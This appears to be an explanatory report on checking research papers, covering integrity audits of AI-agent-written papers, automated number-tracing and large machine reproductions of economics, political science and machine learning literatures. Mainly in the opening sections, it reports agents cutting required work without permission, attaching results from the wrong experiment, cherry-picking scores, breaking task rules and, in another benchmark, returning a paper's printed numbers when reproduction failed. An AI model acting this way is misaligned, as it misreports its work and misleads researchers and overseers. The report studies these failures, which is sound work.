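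In 34 runs, the agent identified a requirement it had missed but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying another approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate study in which agents similarly responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings. Disclosing a shortfall is honest, so such a paper can meet the integrity condition without meeting the scientist's standard.

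In 21 runs, the agent reduced the required work without permission. GLM-5.3 used 16 filters in an image experiment that required 64, because it expected the full version to take too long, although nobody had set a deadline. More time probably would not have helped in general, since an agent's longer runs passed no more questions than its shorter ones.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that doesn't match the experiment may be invented, or the agent may have copied it from the wrong place. To tell these apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, and the rest were mostly settings. They traced 158 of the results to the right source, but not the other 53. Forty-seven of those appeared elsewhere in the agent's files, attached to a different run, metric or experiment, and six did not appear at all.

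The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, "Into the Unknown" estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to something else. One paper gave its new method an accuracy of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different experiment.

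Misplaced numbers can mislead readers as badly as invented ones, but they should be easier to prevent. Software can insert results into a paper directly from labelled files, so the agent never has to retype them.

AI-written citations have a similar problem. According to *OpenBioRQ*, more than 99% of the citations that current agents produce lead to a real source, but about 16% link to the wrong paper.

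The obvious check, searching the agent's files for a number, can't catch misplaced numbers because they are in the files by definition. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched for values they had deliberately made slightly wrong, and 88% of those appeared somewhere in the files because the files contain so many numbers.

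That second result weakens the conclusion that agents rarely invent results. An invented number would often match something by coincidence, and the people checking it would then have classed it as misplaced. One paper reported a figure of 1.57 for the extra operations its method needed, but the only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which may well be a coincidence. The match for the score of 0.9992 is more convincing because both numbers measure the same quantity. Four in five therefore probably overestimates how often an unsupported number was a genuine result in the wrong place.

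### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number as well as its value. It uses no AI model. For each number, it collects the nearby words in the paper, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every matching value in the agent's result files and collects the words that label it there, including the file name. Each match gets a score:

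score = shared words / √(distinct words in both lists × words in the paper's list)

Suppose a paper reports that "reminders raised exam scores by 4.02 points". Without "by" and the number, the claim has five words. If a result file labels the value 4.02 as "exam scores reminders effect", the claim and the label share three words and together contain six distinct words. The score is 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. A timer reading of 4.02 seconds would share no words and score zero.

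A wrong number could still score well by luck, so the checker repeats the search with up to ten nearby values, such as 4.00 and 4.04. It certifies the original number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and higher than all the nearby values.

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, people could trace 78 to the right source, a precision of 92%. But it certified only about 23% of all results. In a separate test sample, people traced 19 of the 31 numbers that it had left uncertified, so a journal that treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. The checker can miss a traceable number when, for example, a sentence reports several results at once, because the extra words dilute the overlap with any one label.

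The checker also skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, years or labels. It therefore could not have caught the paper that reported 400 rounds of training instead of 320.

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 made the opposite trade-off. Given the same evidence as the people doing the labelling, it recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. On results the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers both methods accepted were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using an AI model to sort the rest for human review.

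### When judges disagree

The number of failures also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same checklist. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two models disagreed on eight papers, and Claude passed seven of those. Claude also ran in different software with different access to files, so the choice of model may not be the only reason for the difference.

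If the same proportions held for all 135 papers, the second judge would have passed about 50 and failed about 85. This estimate is very rough because it depends mainly on the 24 sampled papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed. But a drop from 114 failures to 85 would be large, and it would come entirely from changing the judge.

Nobody knows which judge was closer to the truth. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with the opinions of the original scientists, who read some of the AI papers without knowing which agent had written them. GPT-6 Astra agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, but the comparison counted only criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper would have matched them too. Lee and colleagues also didn't ask the scientists whether the papers matched their logs. Nobody has measured either judge's error rates on integrity,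 so the formula that corrects for a checker's errors can't be used here.

GPT-6 Astra may have favoured its own papers, but that probably doesn't explain its lead, because the second judge also found the fewest integrity faults in papers by the two OpenAI models. The second judge is an Anthropic model, and compared with GPT-6 Astra it was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic models, although this difference could be due to chance.

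Both judges also examine only part of each paper. The checklist has two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, while the Claude Opus 5.5 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked contain about 150 numbers each. GPT-6 Astra found few problems with the numbers it examined, but the automatic checker certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 76% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

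Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its main results correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they would need to check more of its numbers by hand to be sure. If they are right, a good integrity verdict gives only as much assurance about the paper's other numbers as a sample can. In a paper where 15 of 150 numbers were wrong, even two chosen at random would both be correct 81% of the time.

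### The ScientistOne audit

An earlier audit compared five AI scientist systems, all running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, examined 75 papers by these systems, which included the later version of the AI Scientist and their own system, ScientistOne. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud servers.

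The researchers re-ran each paper's code to see whether it reproduced the reported score. They also looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched for every reference, and compared the description of the method with the code. They left one problem out of the score check because its results depend on the hardware.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
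|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

Misplaced numbers turned up here too. In one of the AI Scientist's papers, the submitted code scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment. Four of the AI Scientist's seven failures on the score check were of this kind. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, although in one case the misplaced score made the system look worse. Other failures had more innocent causes, such as the missing helper files that crashed five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs when the researchers re-ran them.

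ScientistOne came first or joint first on every check, but the same people built the system and created the audit. The system compares each claim in a draft with its source before finishing a paper, so it was built to avoid the kinds of fault the audit was designed to find. The team also had to adapt the competing systems to the tasks, and it warns that the checks on rules and methods are unfair to the AI Scientist, whose usual way of working did not suit them. The results are good evidence that checking claims during writing can reduce these faults, but an independent team would have to confirm the size of ScientistOne's advantage.

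Even ScientistOne got one method badly wrong. The paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code used no language model.

Some of the verdicts were also close. One of DeepScientist's programs rearranged a table to inflate its score, the same trick that counted against AI-Researcher. Only two of the five LLM judgments flagged it, so the audit recorded it as clean.

### Sampling by system and keeping the logs

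All five systems in the ScientistOne audit used the same language model, so the large differences between them must come mostly from the software around it. Checkers who sample AI-authored papers therefore need to know both the system and the model that produced each paper.

The mix of models matters just as much. In *Into the Unknown*, each agent wrote the same number of papers, and 84% of all the papers failed on integrity. If GPT-6 Astra had written 80% of them and the other agents had split the rest equally, only about 40% would have failed. The average failure rate for AI-authored papers can therefore change a lot when authors switch models, even if no model improves.

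Fifteen papers per model are too few to measure any one model precisely. GPT-6 Astra's four failures are compatible with a true failure rate from 8% to 55%, and a model with no passes could still have a true pass rate of up to 18%. All nine agents also worked on the same 15 directions, which came from scientists who had agreed to take part, so the results are weaker evidence about other fields.

A reader with only the papers would probably miss most of these faults. In the earlier test with planted faults, an LLM judge did little better than guessing until it could see the logs and code. Auditors of AI-authored papers should therefore check the logs as well as the text. Authors would have to keep logs for every paper, because they can't know in advance which ones auditors will choose.

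Agents do not reliably keep such records themselves. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records, although the instructions listed what to provide. It would be safer for the software that runs the agent to save every experiment automatically, as the AI Scientist does. But the files can be very large. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not run their checker on 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the data exceeded their storage or search limits.

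## Reproducing whole literatures by machine instead of sampling them

In *Into the Unknown*, an AI judge graded all 135 papers, so nobody had to pick a sample. Other researchers have used AI agents to check papers written by people, and the largest of these projects covered more than 4,000. Most of these projects only tried to reproduce the papers' results, although a few also ran robustness checks.

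### What people found in 110 papers

People had already done this by hand on a smaller scale. Abel Brodeur's Institute for Replication organises one-day events where small teams start checking published studies. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) describes the first 110 papers checked, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, all from 2022 and 2023.

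The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time, while SCORE's analysts reproduced results at least approximately 74% of the time. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. In the worst cases, a dataset contained many duplicate observations, or the code mislabelled which observations had received the treatment. Re-running the code would not have revealed such errors.

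The teams then changed the analyses, for instance by adding control variables or dropping outliers. Of 2,695 re-estimates of significant results, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The share fell to 64% when a team changed the sample and to 45% when it measured the outcome differently.

The 110 papers are not a random sample. They came from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code, which probably raised the reproduction rate. Most teams chose their paper, usually from a shortlist of about five. About 45% of teams cited the paper's methods as a reason, and a quarter cited the time the work would take. Only 3.6% chose a paper because they doubted its main results, so suspicion can't have lowered the rates much. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the 72% might have been lower if every team had been equally skilled.

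Each paper took a team 13 working days on average, which is why nobody had checked a whole literature this way.

### 4,452 replication packages

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to reproduce published research. They downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in five top economics journals, 4,452 in all.

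For each package, the workflow runs the article's calculations, compares the output with the published findings, and flags any discrepancy. It also tests how far the results move when it leaves out small amounts of data. It then looks for a faster or more accurate way to do the same calculation, and finally it looks for an extra analysis that fits the article's goals and assumptions. In 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times faster, and in 923 it developed an extra analysis.

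The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles (78%), counting their appendices. A misprint in an appendix counts the same as a wrong headline result, and the percentage can be high even if almost every number is right. If each article and its appendix together reported 200 numbers, and each number had a 0.75% chance of disagreeing with the code, about 78% of articles would contain at least one discrepancy, although more than 99% of the numbers would match.

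The sensitivity test also needs careful interpretation. Schwartz and colleagues applied it to 1,908 articles, and in 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a change would be alarming in a paper's main result, but an article may report hundreds of estimates, and one that is close to zero can easily double or change sign.

The count of 3,460 may also change. Schwartz and colleagues are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases, and the calculations for appendices are less complete than those for the articles.

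Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, found what looks like the opposite result in political science. They took a stratified sample of 384 papers, eight per year from each of three leading journals, from 2010 to 2025. The AI model Claude manages the workflow and decides what to do when a run fails, but fixed programs do all the calculations. A program then rounds the code's output to the same number of decimals as the published figure and checks for an exact match.

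Of the 251 papers with an accessible replication package, 237 (94%) reproduced fully. The other 133 had no accessible package, so the workflow fully reproduced about 62% of the sample. The estimated rate for all quantitative papers in the three journals rose from 30% before they adopted new transparency rules in 2015 and 2016 to 80% afterwards. Xu and Yang credit the rules, especially the requirement that someone run the code before publication, although data sharing was becoming more common anyway.

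The 94% and the 78% are compatible because they measure different things. Xu and Yang checked only the estimates in the main text's regression tables, not figures, descriptive tables or simulations. Schwartz and colleagues included appendices and flagged even one mismatch. Xu and Yang's matching could also be too lenient, because their code logs every regression it runs and a common value such as 0.02 could sometimes match the wrong regression. People reviewed the failures, but a false match would have counted as a pass.

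### Machine learning conferences

Papers in machine learning are harder to re-run because one experiment can take days on expensive chips. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that in July 2026 a US company that checks research ran AI agents on all 168 papers presented as talks at the conference ICML. Of these, 92 made at least five claims that an agent could check. In 34 of those 92 papers, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims, and in only eight did they reproduce more than 80%.

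Agents may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each of the other 58 papers, so the article overstates the failure when it says these papers could not be reproduced. Many failures had causes that are not evidence against the finding, such as missing files or outdated software. Four papers depended on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can re-run those experiments. Other failures did contradict what the paper reported. One paper's main selling point was a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

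Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes a much larger effort, in which volunteers picked any paper from the conference, had a coding agent work through its claims one at a time, and published a logbook that an automated judge checked. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of these papers and a falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced.

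Participants chose the papers, so these percentages may not hold for the whole conference. The most useful finding may be that independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Each conflict means at least one team's verdict was wrong or the teams tested different things, and a single attempt per paper would not have revealed it. In one case, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

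### Letting the authors answer

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes a trial at STAI-X 2026, a smaller conference, in which agents audited all 36 accepted papers before publication. Authors first filled in a checklist that stated which script produced each figure and table, how long the script took to run, and what outsiders could not reproduce. An agent then had up to 30 minutes to audit each of the 133 figures and tables.

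The agent's run produced no new results in 85 of the 133 cases. The agents judged that 68 of these needed no action from the authors, for instance because the full experiment would have exceeded the time limit. If those judgments were right, an audit that blamed the authors for every failed run would usually have been wrong. A run that produced results did not rule out problems either, since three of the 48 such runs revealed a mismatch or a gap.

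After human review, the conference sent authors 20 requests about ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, and nine were about a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and the conference eventually closed every request. For six of them, though, the agent recommended closure after confirming only that the missing code now existed, not that it reproduced the results. People also had to correct the agent when it reported one calculation as missing that was elsewhere in the submitted code.

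The researchers later repeated the audit three times on 39 results from those ten papers. The agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them for action. With a blank checklist instead of the authors' answers, they flagged 28, 29 and 27. The authors' answers probably removed some false alarms, but they could also steer an agent away from a real problem. For one table, all three agents followed the checklist's instruction to assemble the numbers from saved results. An agent without that instruction traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

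When someone publishes a machine audit without consulting the original authors, they have no chance to correct its errors before release. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous post in which two AI agents re-analysed the work of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and a third checked the results. The post reported problems but shared no data or code, so nobody could check its analysis. By contrast, the Institute for Replication sends its reports to the original authors before release. About 95% of them replied, and about two thirds of the reproducers said the exchange had improved their report.

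### What full coverage changes

If Schwartz and colleagues had checked 100 packages at random, their figure of 78% would have had a margin of error of about eight points. Checking all 4,452 removes that error, at least for articles that have packages, but it doesn't correct the workflow's own mistakes. Suppose the workflow flags 95% of the articles that contain a discrepancy and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. By the correction formula from earlier, 81% of the articles then contain a discrepancy. If it wrongly flags half of the clean ones instead, the share falls to 62%. Running the workflow on more articles would not narrow that range.

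To narrow the estimate of how many articles contain real discrepancies, people have to check some of the machine's verdicts by hand. Suppose the machine flags 78% of a collection, and people check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged articles chosen at random. If they find real discrepancies in 80 of the flagged articles and 10 of the unflagged ones, the estimate for the whole collection is 0.78 × 80% + 0.22 × 10%, or about 65%, with a margin of error of about 6.2 points. Checking 200 random articles without the machine would have given a margin of about 6.6 points.

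The machine therefore adds little to an estimate of the overall rate, because the estimate's precision still depends on how many articles people check. But it does give information about every article. In this example, a reader would know that a flagged article has an 80% chance of containing a real discrepancy and an unflagged one a 10% chance. With only a sample checked by hand, the reader would know just that any unchecked article has a 64% chance.

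This advantage disappears if the machine flags almost every paper, because the flags then can't help a reader choose between papers. 程 describes a checker based on GPT-5 that searched papers from leading AI conferences for objective errors, such as wrong equations, and flagged at least one in 99.2% of the papers. About 83% of its flags were correct, and it missed about 40% of real errors. To choose between papers, the reader would need to know which errors affect the conclusions.

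Agents can also pass papers wrongly. According to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, agents in another benchmark sometimes returned the numbers printed in a paper when missing materials made reproduction impossible. Xu and Yang's division of labour reduces this risk because the language model never produces the numbers that the program compares.

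A bad rule in an automated workflow can also produce the same false alarm in hundreds of articles, but people who notice it can correct the rule and rerun the workflow on all the articles.

### How quickly the agents improved

The only large randomised comparison of people and AI at reproducing published research tested an earlier generation of models. Brodeur and colleagues ran it at seven events in 2024, when ChatGPT used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published paper, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT as they liked. In a third group, the AI-led teams, people could not read the paper, code or data and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

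| | People only | People using ChatGPT | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 29 of 33 | 30 of 35 | 22 of 35 |

The organisers had reproduced every result beforehand, so each failure to reproduce one was the team's fault. A journal that relied on the AI-led teams would have wrongly failed 63% of these papers. Teams that used ChatGPT also found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes that AI will make people better checkers.

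Newer agents are far better at running code. Xu and Yang's workflow reproduced 94% of the papers with accessible packages, although it had to match more numbers per paper than the 2024 teams did. The comparison is rough because the papers differed and Xu and Yang had adapted their workflow to handle common failures.

Agents have also improved at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a benchmark for AI systems that check policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. That score comes from test cases with one error each, and real papers may contain several errors that interact. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms with an earlier model, so there is no matching figure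 for how often Codex 5.6 Sol's warnings are right.

Agents that choose the analysis themselves agree with published results much less often. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models re-analysed the data from social science studies. Their estimates came within 0.05 of the original on the Cohen's *d* scale for 24% of studies and within 0.20 for 50%. SCORE's human analysts reached 34% and 57% on their own set of papers. The gap may be partly due to the models sometimes using data from later replications, which tend to show weaker effects.

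### Re-running the code and testing the claim

A reproduction tests more of a paper when it starts from the raw data than when it starts from the final dataset. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that the Institute for Replication had teams check 64 recent articles from one psychology journal. They found that 58% were fully reproducible from the final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. A machine that re-runs only the final analysis will miss mistakes in cleaning the data and building the variables.

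Even a reproduction from raw data follows the authors' choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents vary those choices in 324 papers. Each paper used one of 13 natural experiments, which are events that affect some firms or investors and not others. In one, the US stock market regulator changed short-selling rules for only some stocks.

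A *multiverse analysis* runs every combination of the defensible choices. In the study of exam reminders, the analyst could include or exclude the twelve pupils who changed school, adjust or not adjust for earlier grades, and use raw or standardised scores. These three choices, with two options each, give eight analyses. If the reminders significantly raise scores in two of the eight, the *share supported* is 25%.

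Gao and Xiao's agents first rebuilt each paper's data and tried to reproduce its main estimate. One agent then listed the choices behind the estimate, and a second rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid. The second agent kept the valid and questionable options for the four to eight choices that mattered most, which produced 192 analyses for a typical paper. To stop the agents from picking options because of the results they produced, Gao and Xiao made them finalize the list before estimating any alternative. The agents also could not read published criticism of the paper.

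The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, only 25% of the alternative analyses gave a significant effect in the published direction, and for 23% of the claims none did. The direction was more stable than the significance, since 68% of the analyses gave an estimate with the same sign as the published one.

Reproduction was a useful sign that a claim was robust, but it did not guarantee it. Claims that the agents had reproduced held in 41% of the alternative analyses on average, compared with 14% for the rest. Support for the reproduced claims also fell as the analysis moved further from the original. When the agents applied their own test of significance, the papers' own analyses supported 81% of these claims. On average, 64% of analyses with one choice changed supported the claim, as did 47% of those with three or more changed.

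These results look much worse than the 72% in the Institute for Replication's project, but much of the gap comes from differences in method. The human teams started from the original data and tried whatever changes they thought reasonable. The agents often changed several things at once and usually had to rebuild the data from newer versions of the databases, since they found the original data or code for only 20 papers. They reproduced 83% of the claims for which they found such materials, compared with 39% of the others. Some of the apparent fragility may therefore come from imperfect copies of the data. The agents also made mistakes, and their own audits still listed serious unresolved problems for 69 papers when the process ended.

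Gao and Xiao don't think a credible study must hold in every analysis, because a true effect can lose significance when a choice of method adds noise. The 25% is therefore not the share of finance papers that are right. But it shows that rerunning the same code doesn't resolve most of the uncertainty about a claim, however many papers a machine covers.

Gao and Xiao also had the same selection problem as SCORE, because papers stayed in only if they were feasible to reproduce. They set out to cover every paper that a database listed for their experiments, but could include only 201 of the 337, mostly because the agents couldn't get the data for the others. They then added 123 papers from outside the list.

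Machines can also replicate studies when new data keep arriving. As Schwartz and colleagues mention, a 2026 study by Muravyev used language models to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original period. Few fields outside finance produce suitable new data so regularly.

### Machine checks of AI-authored papers

Researchers built most of these methods for human papers and have tried only some of them on AI-authored ones. Chen and colleagues' agent checked 54 papers from Agents4Science, and other teams have audited agents' own logs. In the largest attempt, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an AI verifier to check 1,000 papers from Project APE. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes the results from *The Economist*. The verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them.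 Some of the severe errors invalidated the main result.

The figure of 842 depends on the verifier's accuracy, but correcting for its mistakes would probably still leave many papers with severe errors. If all the severe flags were wrong for a fifth of the 842 papers, 674 would still contain a severe error.

*The Economist* also wanted a human comparison. The company Refine randomly chose 100 papers that five top economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, flagging 4,158 issues in total, and a person looked over the serious errors. Only one paper in ten had a grave error. With a sample of 100, that is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 18%.

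The gap between 84% and 10% is too large to be sampling error. But the two checks used different AI tools and may have used different standards for a serious error, and only in the second did a person reportedly look at each paper. The human-written papers had also passed peer review at journals that reject most submissions, while APE publishes its papers without any such filter. A fairer test would run one verifier on both groups, with authorship hidden, and have people check a random sample of its verdicts.

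There is no known multiverse analysis of AI-authored papers. APE's archive would suit one better than the finance literature did, for two reasons. Gao and Xiao's agents mostly lacked the authors' data and code for the finance papers, and a single list of defensible choices could be used for APE's hundreds of difference-in-differences papers.

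## Whether replication can keep pace with the volume of papers

Machines have made some checks much easier to run, but they have also made papers easier to produce. The largest machine check of economics research covered 4,452 articles. In the first eight months of 2026, researchers posted more than 50 times as many new papers to arXiv, a website for sharing *preprints* (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed).

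### How fast output is growing

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports 27% more preprints on arXiv from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Mathematics preprints rose by 34%. Submissions to some conferences grew faster. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, but its public list for 2027 has 1,665. STOC's organisers also report that submissions to ICLR tripled in a year.

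| | Previous year | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arXiv preprints, January to August | 181,595 | 230,322 | 27% |
| Mathematics preprints, January to August | 31,613 | 42,236 | 34% |
| STOC submissions | about 800 | 1,665 | about 100% |
| ICLR submissions | 20,000 | 60,000 | 200% |

If these rates continued, arXiv would take almost ten years to grow tenfold, and ICLR about two.

AI probably explains much of the recent growth, but nobody has measured how much. According to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of mathematics preprints that disclosed any AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Disclosure depends on authors' honesty and on what they think counts. NeurIPS ran an AI detector on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a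 view, and the detector flagged 28% as significantly AI-written. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. That would also help checkers list the AI-authored papers from which to draw random samples.

Nee and colleagues cite two large studies of productivity. In one, researchers whose writing showed signs of language model use produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. In the other, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't. Both studies were observational, and ambitious researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI's true effect on output could be smaller.

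The extra papers in the mathematics data come partly from authors posting more often. The number of authors grew by only 17%, half as fast as the number of preprints. The number of authors with at least ten preprints in eight months rose from 107 to 289, and the most prolific author had 44, compared with 20 the year before. Of the authors with at least five preprints, 267 had posted none in the same months of the previous two years, up from 90.

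A fully automated system can go much faster than any of them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the AI Scientist wrote papers for about $15 each and that FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

### Three meanings of keeping pace

Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year and a tenth of them are bad. Its checkers test 100 papers at random and never make a mistake, so they catch about ten bad papers and leave 990. Output then grows to 100,000 papers, with a tenth still bad. The number of checks the field now needs depends on what it wants to keep the same:

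| What stays the same | Checks at 10,000 papers | Checks at 100,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error of the estimated failure rate | 100 | 101 |
| Coverage (1% of papers) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Number of undetected bad papers (990) | 100 | 90,100 |

As the earlier arithmetic showed, keeping the same margin of error takes almost no extra work, but only for a single estimate covering the whole field. If ten AI systems wrote the papers and readers wanted an equally precise estimate for each, the checkers would have to do about 1,000 checks.

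Checking a constant share of papers keeps each paper's chance of a check at 1%, but deterrence may not require that much. If the same authors each write ten times as many papers, 100 checks will reach each author as often as before. An author whose whole record would lose credibility after one failed replication then has as much to fear as before. If the growth comes from new authors, the same 100 checks will reach a smaller share of authors.

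Keeping the number of undetected errors constant is far harder. With perfect checkers, all the undetected errors are in unchecked papers. To hold them at 990, the field can leave only 9,900 papers unchecked, as before, and has to check the other 90,100. Real checkers may be unable to hold errors to that number at all. If they overlook a tenth of bad papers, they would miss 1,000 of the 10,000 even if they tested every paper.

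The field could also reach this goal by making fewer mistakes. If only 1% of the 100,000 papers were bad, checking 1,000 papers would again leave 990 bad ones undetected. Tools that help authors find errors before publication could therefore do more than a large increase in checks afterwards.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a theorem requires no new data. The theorem follows from its assumptions if every step of its proof is valid, and a computer can check every step once someone has *formalised* the proof, that is, translated it into a language such as Lean.

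Formalisation used to be extremely slow. Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The grant would have covered only part of the proof, because the plan was to assume results already known in the 1980s. In September 2026, an AI system formalised the theorem. Armstrong (2026) describes in *Autoformalization is now very easy* how he and his collaborators formalised a 145-page research paper in about 36 hours.

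If every mathematics preprint took 36 hours to formalise, keeping up with the 42,236 posted from January to August 2026 would require about 260 formalisations running at once. Ten times as many preprints would require about 2,600. That is a lot of computing, but it needs no new laboratories or volunteers. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposes a $112.5 million grant contest to formalise all of mathematics within five years.

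Some papers will take much longer than Armstrong's. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading AI models on 341 formalisation tasks and found that success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether the model could build definitions and intermediate results that Lean's library lacked. Each addition to the library can make later papers easier to formalise, so formalisation may be the one kind of check that takes less work per paper as the number of papers grows. But the additions have to be good enough to reuse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a badly run one would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

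People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor stress in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. If a definition is subtly wrong, Lean may have verified a different theorem. Armstrong's 145 pages became about 270,000 lines of code. Nobody will read all of them, but a reader needs to understand only the main statement and the definitions behind it. If that took an expert one hour per paper, checking ten times as many preprints as appeared in those eight months would take about 420,000 hours. Coverage in mathematics can therefore hold at ten times the output only if authors do most of this reading themselves.

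### Re-running computational studies

The Institute for Replication's teams took 13 working days on average to reproduce a published economics or political science paper by hand. At that pace, checking 1% of 100,000 papers would take about 60 teams a full year, and completing the 90,100 checks in the table in the same time would take more than 5,000 teams.

Automation could cut this cost sharply. *The Replication Engine*, by Brodeur and Barbarioli, proposes a service that would reproduce 15,000 papers in three years for $10 million, or about $670 each. At that price, 1,000 checks would cost $670,000 and 90,100 would cost about $60 million. Much of the $10 million would pay for building the software, so later checks should be cheaper. But the budget includes only $1 million for cloud computing, or about $67 per paper, and some machine learning experiments cost far more than that to run once.

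For papers that come with their data and code and need little computing, the share that gets replicated can therefore stay the same even if ten times as many are published. Quantitative social science is a good candidate because many of its studies use the same public surveys, standard models and similar tables, as Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*. Their prototype writes analysis code from a paper's description of its methods, compares the output with the published tables, and revises the code until the two nearly match. They demonstrated it on one sociology paper from 1996.

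All of these are reproductions or robustness checks. Kubota and colleagues note that even flawless code can't make up for invalid data, and people who fabricate data usually keep it private. When thousands of papers use the same public survey, a fault in it can also affect them all, and every one may still reproduce perfectly.

### Studies that need new data

Replicating a laboratory, field or human-subject study takes about as much work as the original, and often more. In SCORE, the median replication had about two and a half times as many participants as the median original. The project involved 865 researchers and took about seven years to publish 164 replications, along with its reproductions and re-analyses. Brodeur and Barbarioli mention that Many Labs, an earlier project in psychology, replicated fewer than 30 studies over several years.

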